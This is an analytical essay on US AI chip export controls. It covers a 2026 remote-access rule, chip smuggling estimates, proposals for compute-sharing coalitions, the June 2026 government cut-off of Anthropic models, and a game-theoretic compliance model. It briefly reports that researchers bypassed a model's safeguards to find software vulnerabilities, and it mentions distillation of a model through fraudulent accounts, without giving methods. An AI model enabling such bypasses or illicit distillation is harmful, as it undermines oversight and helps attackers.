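Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on a Sunday. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security release about the use of American chips through data centres in third countries, is dated the same day. The rule, which the bureau filed the next day and which took effect on 19 November, also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore. According to the release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. The State Department had organised the declaration, so one part of the US government was offering Singapore partnership while others were announcing distrust.

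Two other signatories, the Emirates and Qatar, were in the same position as Singapore. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the one they belong to. Three of the nine partners in San Francisco therefore need US permission to buy the technology that the group exists to share. If membership were a club benefit, it would at least shorten the licensing process.

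The limits on remote access apply everywhere, including Japan. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the Chinese company Tencent was using Nvidia chips through a Japanese data-centre operator. The licence threshold is 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s. This is less than half of what the tiered rule would have let a small buyer buy each year without using its country's quota, so a data centre can need a licence without doing much Chinese business.

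An operator can't avoid the requirement by buying the chips first and finding Chinese customers later, because a change of use also requires a licence. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid it either. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, but a large internet company could train a language model on the same kind of chip. Operators therefore need to know what their Chinese customers are running as well as who they are.

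The threshold counts separate data centres together only if they are networked, so a Chinese firm could in principle rent 700 H100s in each of twenty unconnected centres. This would suit a firm running a finished model for many users, but training a large model needs thousands of chips in constant communication. The rule should therefore hamper training, which the bureau says it most wants to prevent, more than everyday use. Officials will judge applications case by case, so even large-scale renting isn't banned outright.

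The five-country requirement treats companies in the same country differently. An American cloud company can send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia if it reports them, while a Malaysian company building one there has to apply. This follows the logic of the Gulf arrangements, in which American operators do the supervising. It also gives American companies a commercial advantage, which host governments will notice. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises questions about how Washington chose the countries, whether it can enforce the rule and what compliance will cost.

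EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore was reviewing the rule. In the model, the episode probably lowers c, a partner's estimate of the chance that Washington will deliver the benefits of membership. According to its summary, the rule sets penalties for countries that tolerate evasion and lets the commerce secretary add more countries after consulting colleagues. The summary includes no reward for countries that prevent evasion, but the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still add one.

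### How many chips reach China

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved, because successful shipments leave few records. The best-known estimate, from a 2025 CNAS paper on chip smuggling, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers had to infer the total from press reports, online listings and court cases. Even the lower end would be enough for a serious training run, and the median is nearly three times the quota that the tiered rule would have given a middle-group country for about three years.

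The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its rules that spring. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of a scheme to supply China, and that the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors. The Malaysian customs seizure of October 2026 was worth about half of one percent of that alleged purchase.

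These figures exclude chip rentals, which involve no smuggling. Adding rented chips to smuggled ones would give a better idea of the compute China gets from abroad, but no one has a reliable total for either.

Passing chips to China can be confused with renting compute to Chinese customers, as the case of Megaspeed shows. The Singapore company began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, and The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, many of them for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. American and Singaporean officials looked into whether it had passed chips to China. Nvidia said it had visited the company's sites and had no reason to think any chips had gone missing. If that is right, Megaspeed may only have rented compute to Chinese customers while American rules allowed it, as many data centres in the region did.

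An investigator can check whether chips have been diverted by comparing purchase records with the chips on site. Electricity bills offer a second check, which can expose dummy servers that might pass a visual inspection. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts under load, so 10,000 chips need about 12.5 megawatts before cooling. If a site bought 10,000 chips and never uses more than 4 megawatts, most of the chips are either idle or gone.

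A year after the first reports about Megaspeed, the public evidence is still inconclusive. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) says that House Democrats are seeking records and asking whether American officials mishandled the investigation. If the United States can't show that it pursued its own leads, it is in a weak position to accuse Singapore or Malaysia of ignoring violations.

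### Telling tolerance from incapacity

To use its new penalties fairly, Washington has to distinguish governments that tolerate evasion from those that can't control their firms. How a government responds when it could act is better evidence than the amount of diversion, because more chips may be diverted through a busy port with honest officials than through a quiet one with corrupt officials.

| Situation | A tolerant government | A government short of capacity |
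|---|---|---|
| It receives a specific, checkable tip | Asks for more proof and lets the matter drop | Acts, perhaps slowly or badly |
| Its law has a gap | Leaves the gap open | Seeks new powers or improvises with old ones |
| Another state offers help | Declines inspections and data sharing | Accepts, and may ask for more |
| The suspect is well connected | Loses interest | Carries on, with difficulty |

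Singapore has a fairly good record on this test. Its ministers have said that it isn't obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Yet in February 2025 its police raided 22 locations after an anonymous tip and arrested nine people. Singapore had no law against breaking American export controls, so the police charged three people with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about where servers would end up. The government put the value of the servers at about $390 million.

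Malaysia is harder to classify because it has seized smuggled chips but still lets data centres withhold their customers' identities. However, few governments had reason to regard renting chips as evasion before the November rule. A better test will be whether Malaysia starts requiring disclosure now that Washington has made its position clear.

How much anyone can learn from these responses depends partly on whether the sender shares good tips. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a government tolerates diversion. Given a good tip, a tolerant government fails to act 90% of the time and an incapable one 40%. If the government fails to act, the chance that it is tolerant rises to 49%, and a second, independent failure raises it to 68%. But if Washington never shares a good tip, a tolerant government might fail to act 95% of the time and an incapable one 90%. Inaction then raises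 the estimate only from 30% to 31%.

Singapore has said that Washington gave it little information, so an easy first step would be to send governments specific evidence and record what they do with it. This would also let a government that lacked only information act.

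## Whether technology sharing could hold an AI compute coalition

Washington used the November rule to threaten governments that tolerate evasion, but offered no reward for preventing it. Several writers have proposed coalitions that would reward cooperation with access to chips, computing power or AI models.

### Five proposals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for an "entente" of democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. They would secure the AI supply chain, keep chips and chipmaking tools from their adversaries, and share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that supported their strategy. Amodei gave more detailed terms in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Members would share chips and tools freely with one another, defend each other, coordinate safety rules and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start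 with democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the denial of chips and tools.

Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, calls this a simplistic contest between good democracies and bad autocracies. There is also a practical problem, because the Emirates and Qatar are not democracies, yet they buy a lot of chips and Washington already treats them as partners. CNAS (2025) recommends continuing to build data centres with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop them overtaking the United States in compute.

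*Chips for Peace*, by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), takes the nuclear bargain as its model. Members would regulate frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems), share its benefits, and keep dangerous systems from non-members. An international body would set standards, members would write them into their own laws, and inspectors and other members would check the results. A member that broke the rules could lose access to hardware and software.

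*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies. Members would refuse goods containing AI from uncertified jurisdictions and might also refuse to sell them chips, according to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by co-authors Trager, Kreps and Harack.

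Haydn Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would work with an international agency that checks how countries regulate AI. He thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the research centre GovAI, compares ways to share AI's benefits without settling on one.

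| Proposal | What members would share | With whom | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's entente | Chips, chipmaking tools, economic benefits, defence | Democracies, then others that meet its standards | Deny the technology to adversaries, coordinate safety rules, reject AI-powered repression |
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Subsidised models, computing capacity, training or cash | Most willing states, especially poorer ones | Regulate frontier AI and keep dangerous systems from non-members |
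| Trager and colleagues' certification | Trade in AI goods, possibly chips | Certified jurisdictions | Meet international standards for civilian AI |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Large imports of advanced chips | States that the agency finds compliant | Regulate frontier AI and track chips |
| Dennis and colleagues' options | Compute, data and skills; access to AI systems; money | Mainly low- and middle-income countries | Varies, from none to joining safety agreements or supporting export controls |

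Most of these conditions concern how a country regulates its own AI developers. A government could meet them and still let its traders supply China, so a denial coalition would have to add a duty to police trade. Amodei's version comes closest to including one.

The argument that sharing could then hold the coalition together has six premises:

1. The benefit is valuable and hard to get elsewhere.
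2. The sender can withdraw it.
3. The sender can see how members behave.
4. Members believe that they will get the benefit if they comply.
5. The benefit outweighs lost trade and the target's retaliation.
6. Sharing does not itself leak the technology to the target.

### Substitutes for American technology

Chips are the hardest benefit to replace. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main Chinese AI chip of 2025, has a total processing performance of about 12,000, which is about three-quarters that of Nvidia's H100 and a fifth that of the B300, the chip in Nvidia's GB300 systems. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in late 2025 that the gap would widen, because Huawei's published plans showed slower progress than Nvidia's.

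Huawei also has few chips to spare. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Together, they would match the processing performance of about 120,000 B300s. That is roughly a quarter of what the Emirates hoped to import each year under its 2025 understanding with Washington, assuming those imports were B300s. Chinese developers would want most of Huawei's output. But Chinese production may have grown faster than these figures suggest, and a small country needs far fewer chips than the Emirates.

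Models are easier to replace. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and trail the strongest American models by some months. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated early in 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. A government that worries about losing access may accept a slightly weaker model that no one else can switch off. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), the Oxford professor Sandra Wachter questions whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify an all-out race. A lag of several months matters more in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model.

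Even a free model needs chips to run, so good Chinese models can make American chips more useful to a third-party state while reducing its need for American models. The strongest reward the coalition can offer is therefore a steady supply of chips.

### What the sender can take back

Each form of sharing gives the sender a different amount of control afterwards.

| Benefit | How quickly the sender can withdraw it | What the member keeps |
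|---|---|---|
| Chips already delivered | It mostly can't | Years of use, perhaps without repairs or software updates |
| Cloud computing run by the sender's companies | Days or less | Its own data and the results of past work |
| Access to a model over the internet | Hours | Past outputs |
| Future chip supplies | From the next delivery | Its existing chips, which gradually fall behind |

Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones soon make them uncompetitive. If a member lost its supplies while the compute of countries that could still buy chips doubled every year, its compute relative to theirs would halve each year, falling to an eighth after three years. That would seriously harm a country trying to build an AI industry, but the threat would be a weaker deterrent to a government that expected to leave office next year, because all its data centres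 would still work on the day of the cut-off.

Cloud access gives the sender faster control. Dennis and colleagues note that a provider can adjust or withdraw it as needed, without recovering any hardware. But that control also gives a cautious government good reason not to run its hospitals or armed forces on a foreign cloud.

### Seeing what members do

Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identifier and recording every transfer in a registry. A minimal version would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC (the Taiwanese manufacturer), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits could check whether the chips were where the registry listed them. This would help against smuggling, but it wouldn't reveal who was renting the chips, so data centres would also have to report their large customers.

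The coalition also needs to judge governments, and Trager and colleagues' certification is meant to do this. One of their models is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering. It put the Emirates on its "grey list" of countries under extra monitoring in March 2022. The Emirates tightened their supervision and left the list in February 2024. That is encouraging, because the federal government had been reluctant to police Dubai traders' dealings with Iran. The case suggests that outside assessors can get a government to improve its laws, staffing and prosecutions, but it is weaker evidence that less illicit money moved.

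O'Keefe concedes that nobody yet knows whether members could verify compliance at an acceptable cost, and notes that nuclear inspections took decades to develop. Monitoring chips seems feasible within a few years, but judging a government's intentions will remain difficult.

### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and says Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The order treated citizens of allied countries the same as citizens of China.

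The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by Dawn, Lutnick justified the order by saying he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Spencer Fane traces the order to Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. This capability could help an attacker break into computer systems, and a government that believes an adversary may already know how to bypass the safeguards has a reason to act before consulting anyone.

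Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the evidence justified the order. According to the company, officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, the vulnerabilities were minor, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress also ask whether the department skipped required consultation and what facts supported its finding of a military intelligence risk.

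European politicians quickly adopted the phrase "kill switch". Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, quotes a European Commission spokesperson who accepted the case for safety measures but said they should not discriminate against trusted partners. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports similar alarm in Canada and the Netherlands. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the order as a step towards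 making such cut-offs normal.

*Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (Chandler, 2026) reports that by 22 June Britain and the EU were lobbying for exemptions. Washington eased the order for Americans first. In the last full week of June, it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

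Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable returned the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

No coalition agreement guaranteed allies access to these models, so the order did not break a specific promise. But allied governments had done nothing to prompt it, and their good conduct did not protect them. A reward for restraint is a much weaker incentive if a state can lose it while complying.

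Critics argue that the order will push allies towards their own technology. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage at first but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* counts about 46 governments paying for some 135 national AI projects and names distrust of the United States as a leading motive. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied governments' reactions as mixed and reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts asked Washington to lift the order.

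There is little sign so far that allies have left the coalition over the cut-off. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration within weeks of it. The European Commission announced its plan to triple data-centre capacity on 3 June, nine days before the cut-off, so the order can't have caused the plan. Nolan reports that the wider package aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years, though the financing is still unsettled. The cut-off probably strengthened support for such spending, but Europe will depend on American technology for years whatever it decides.

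### Selling chips to the target

Partners have another reason to doubt Washington. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The government arranged to collect its share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing that the January 2026 rule requires. If each chip sold for $30,000, the government would receive $750 million of the $3 billion from selling 100,000 chips.

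The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. It is also stronger than Huawei's 910C. The administration argues that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take revenue from Huawei, while Nvidia's newest chips stay off limits. The rule also limits sales to half the volume American customers buy. China's government held up many of the first purchases to protect its own chipmakers, which suggests that it too thought the sales might weaken them.

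Critics reply that China gets compute it could not make for itself. The MATCH Act would also press the Dutch to give up sales to China while the American government earns a fee from sales there, which is awkward for the coalition. The United States may still be withholding more than the Dutch are, but a Dutch minister will find that hard to explain to ASML's workers.

### Rerunning the compliance model

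In the compliance model, the June order lowers c, the chance that the sender delivers the member benefit. The H200 sales mainly lower V, the security a state gains from its own restraint, because withholding a technology achieves less when the sender is selling something similar.

At a 0.7 chance of detection and the earlier illustrative values, the condition for complying is:

2 + 0.7 × (12c + 12) ≥ 14

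When c falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the left-hand side drops from about 17.1 to 12.9, and the state switches from complying to defecting. The state complies only if c is at least about 0.43, or at least 0.67 if the H200 sales also reduce V to zero.

| Change to the model | Left-hand side | Outcome (right-hand side is 14) |
|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0.8) | 17.1 | Complies |
| c falls to 0.3 | 12.9 | Defects |
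| c falls to 0.3 and V to 0 | 10.9 | Defects |
| c falls to 0.3 and k rises to 1 | 15.0 | Complies |

The drop to 0.3 is an assumption, since nobody has measured how far the episode lowered allied confidence. The last row allows for an opposite effect, because cutting off allies within hours may also persuade them that the government would carry out its threats. That raises k, the chance that it imposes a penalty, and the state then complies out of fear, without expecting a reward.

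A sender could also try to make up for low confidence with a larger offer. With confidence (c) at 0.3, the member benefit would have to rise 43%, from 12 to about 17, before the state complied. Restoring confidence to 0.43 would also secure compliance, without a larger offer.

### Whether access outweighs what members give up

For states that host data centres, access to chips can be worth more than Chinese business. In the earlier example, serving Chinese customers added about $25 million a year to the income of a centre with 10,000 H100s. If losing its chip supply stopped the centre from adding another 10,000, it would miss out on about $123 million a year in revenue. If a third of that was profit, the loss would be about $41 million a year, more than the centre gained from its Chinese customers.

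This calculation holds only if the centre can find other customers. Some Malaysian operators depend so heavily on Chinese customers that turning them away could eliminate most of their income. A host also has to want to expand. The reward therefore works best on a country with ambitious plans and a broad range of customers, which fits the Emirates better than parts of Malaysia's industry.

Technology sharing works less well on states that supply chipmaking tools. The Netherlands and Japan can already buy American chips, so a promise of access adds little unless Washington threatens to take it away. The gains from AI would also spread across their economies, while the losses from export controls would fall on ASML and Tokyo Electron. A side payment to those companies, such as guaranteed orders from new fabs in allied countries, would address this better than access to a model.

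The benefit-sharing proposals aim mostly at poorer countries, many of which have no technology that China needs and little to re-export. Dennis and colleagues note that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, which limits what they could gain from AI systems. Sharing with these countries may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it would do little to keep technology from China.

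None of the five proposals includes a specific fund for members that China punishes. Amodei offers mutual defence, which would help against an attack but not against a ban on a member's exports. O'Keefe comes closest, treating shared benefits as compensation for the burdens of regulation and non-proliferation. The Dutch experience with Nexperia suggests that retaliation can come within days, so a fund would have to pay quickly to be useful.

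### Leaks from sharing

O'Keefe warns that a state could accept computing equipment and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep both. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run it. They are the riskiest thing to share because a thief can copy them without removing anything. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company could yet reliably stop organised cybercriminals from stealing its weights, let alone a state's intelligence services. Each additional country that holds a copy gives those services another place to steal it from.

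Selling access to a model over the internet is safer, because the weights stay with the developer. But users can still collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models. An allied government that receives generous access would have to prevent people in its country from reselling it.

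Chips can be smuggled or rented to outsiders, but their number limits the damage, and smuggled chips go out of date. Leaks of a finished model or a training method have no such limit. Similarly, evidence from nuclear cooperation showed that help with reactors and medicine carried less risk than help with enrichment. A coalition that shares chips in instalments, runs models on its own servers and keeps weights and training methods secret could probably keep leakage tolerable. It would also give members less of the independence that many of them say they want.

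### Making the promise more believable

The simplest improvement would be advance notice. Washington could promise trusted partners, say, 30 days' warning before restricting their access, or at least exempt allied governments and hospitals from sudden orders. Notice would have given European users time to move their work in June. But officials act suddenly when they fear a security breach, and 30 days would let an adversary keep using the model or a misbehaving member hoard chips. An exception for emergencies would have covered the June order too, so European users would still have had no warning. A standing list of approved allied users is more promising, because officials could leave those users connected while they investigated.

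Long-term supply contracts would give a partner a delivery schedule and compensation if deliveries stopped, and would help it raise money for data centres. But a chip company can't promise that the government will keep granting licences, and in 1982 President Reagan applied his pipeline ban to contracts that firms had already signed. The American government could promise compensation itself, though a later Congress might refuse to pay. If a contract allowed no suspension, the partner could defect and still receive its chips.

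Shared facilities would give each side something to lose. Dennis and colleagues suggest pooling compute as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN, and Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together. The nuclear industry tried something similar in the 1970s, when Iran lent about $1 billion to Eurodif, a French-led uranium enrichment plant, and was due to receive a tenth of its output. Iran cancelled the arrangement after its 1979 revolution and later asked for the uranium, but France refused to supply it. Iranian officials have since cited the dispute as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

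Shared work can also leak. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An allied AI laboratory would have many more people to screen than a national one.

A joint organisation could require a vote, or at least a hearing, before any member restricted another's access. O'Keefe wants procedures that check the unilateral impulses of powerful members. Requiring a vote or hearing would do the most to restore confidence, because it addresses the problem allies saw in June. Washington is also least likely to accept this change, since it would give other governments a say over American security decisions. Amodei's coalition would leave every nation with full authority over its own affairs, so it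 would not have prevented the June order. A veto like CoCom's would not have helped either, because members could use it to block trade but not to make another member allow it.

Controls built into the hardware would let a sender withdraw chips it had already delivered. Belfield mentions chips that report their location, limit how many other chips they can connect to, or stop working unless someone authorises them. If authorisation needed keys from several governments, no single government could switch the chips off. O'Keefe cautions that nobody knows how well such mechanisms would resist a determined state. Buyers would also see a remote off switch as the danger they discovered in June. When China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 about supposed back doors in the H20, the company publicly denied that its chips had kill switches, because customers might otherwise turn to Huawei.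 Chips that only report their location would avoid most of this objection, because they would make diversion easier to detect without giving Washington another way to cut off a partner.
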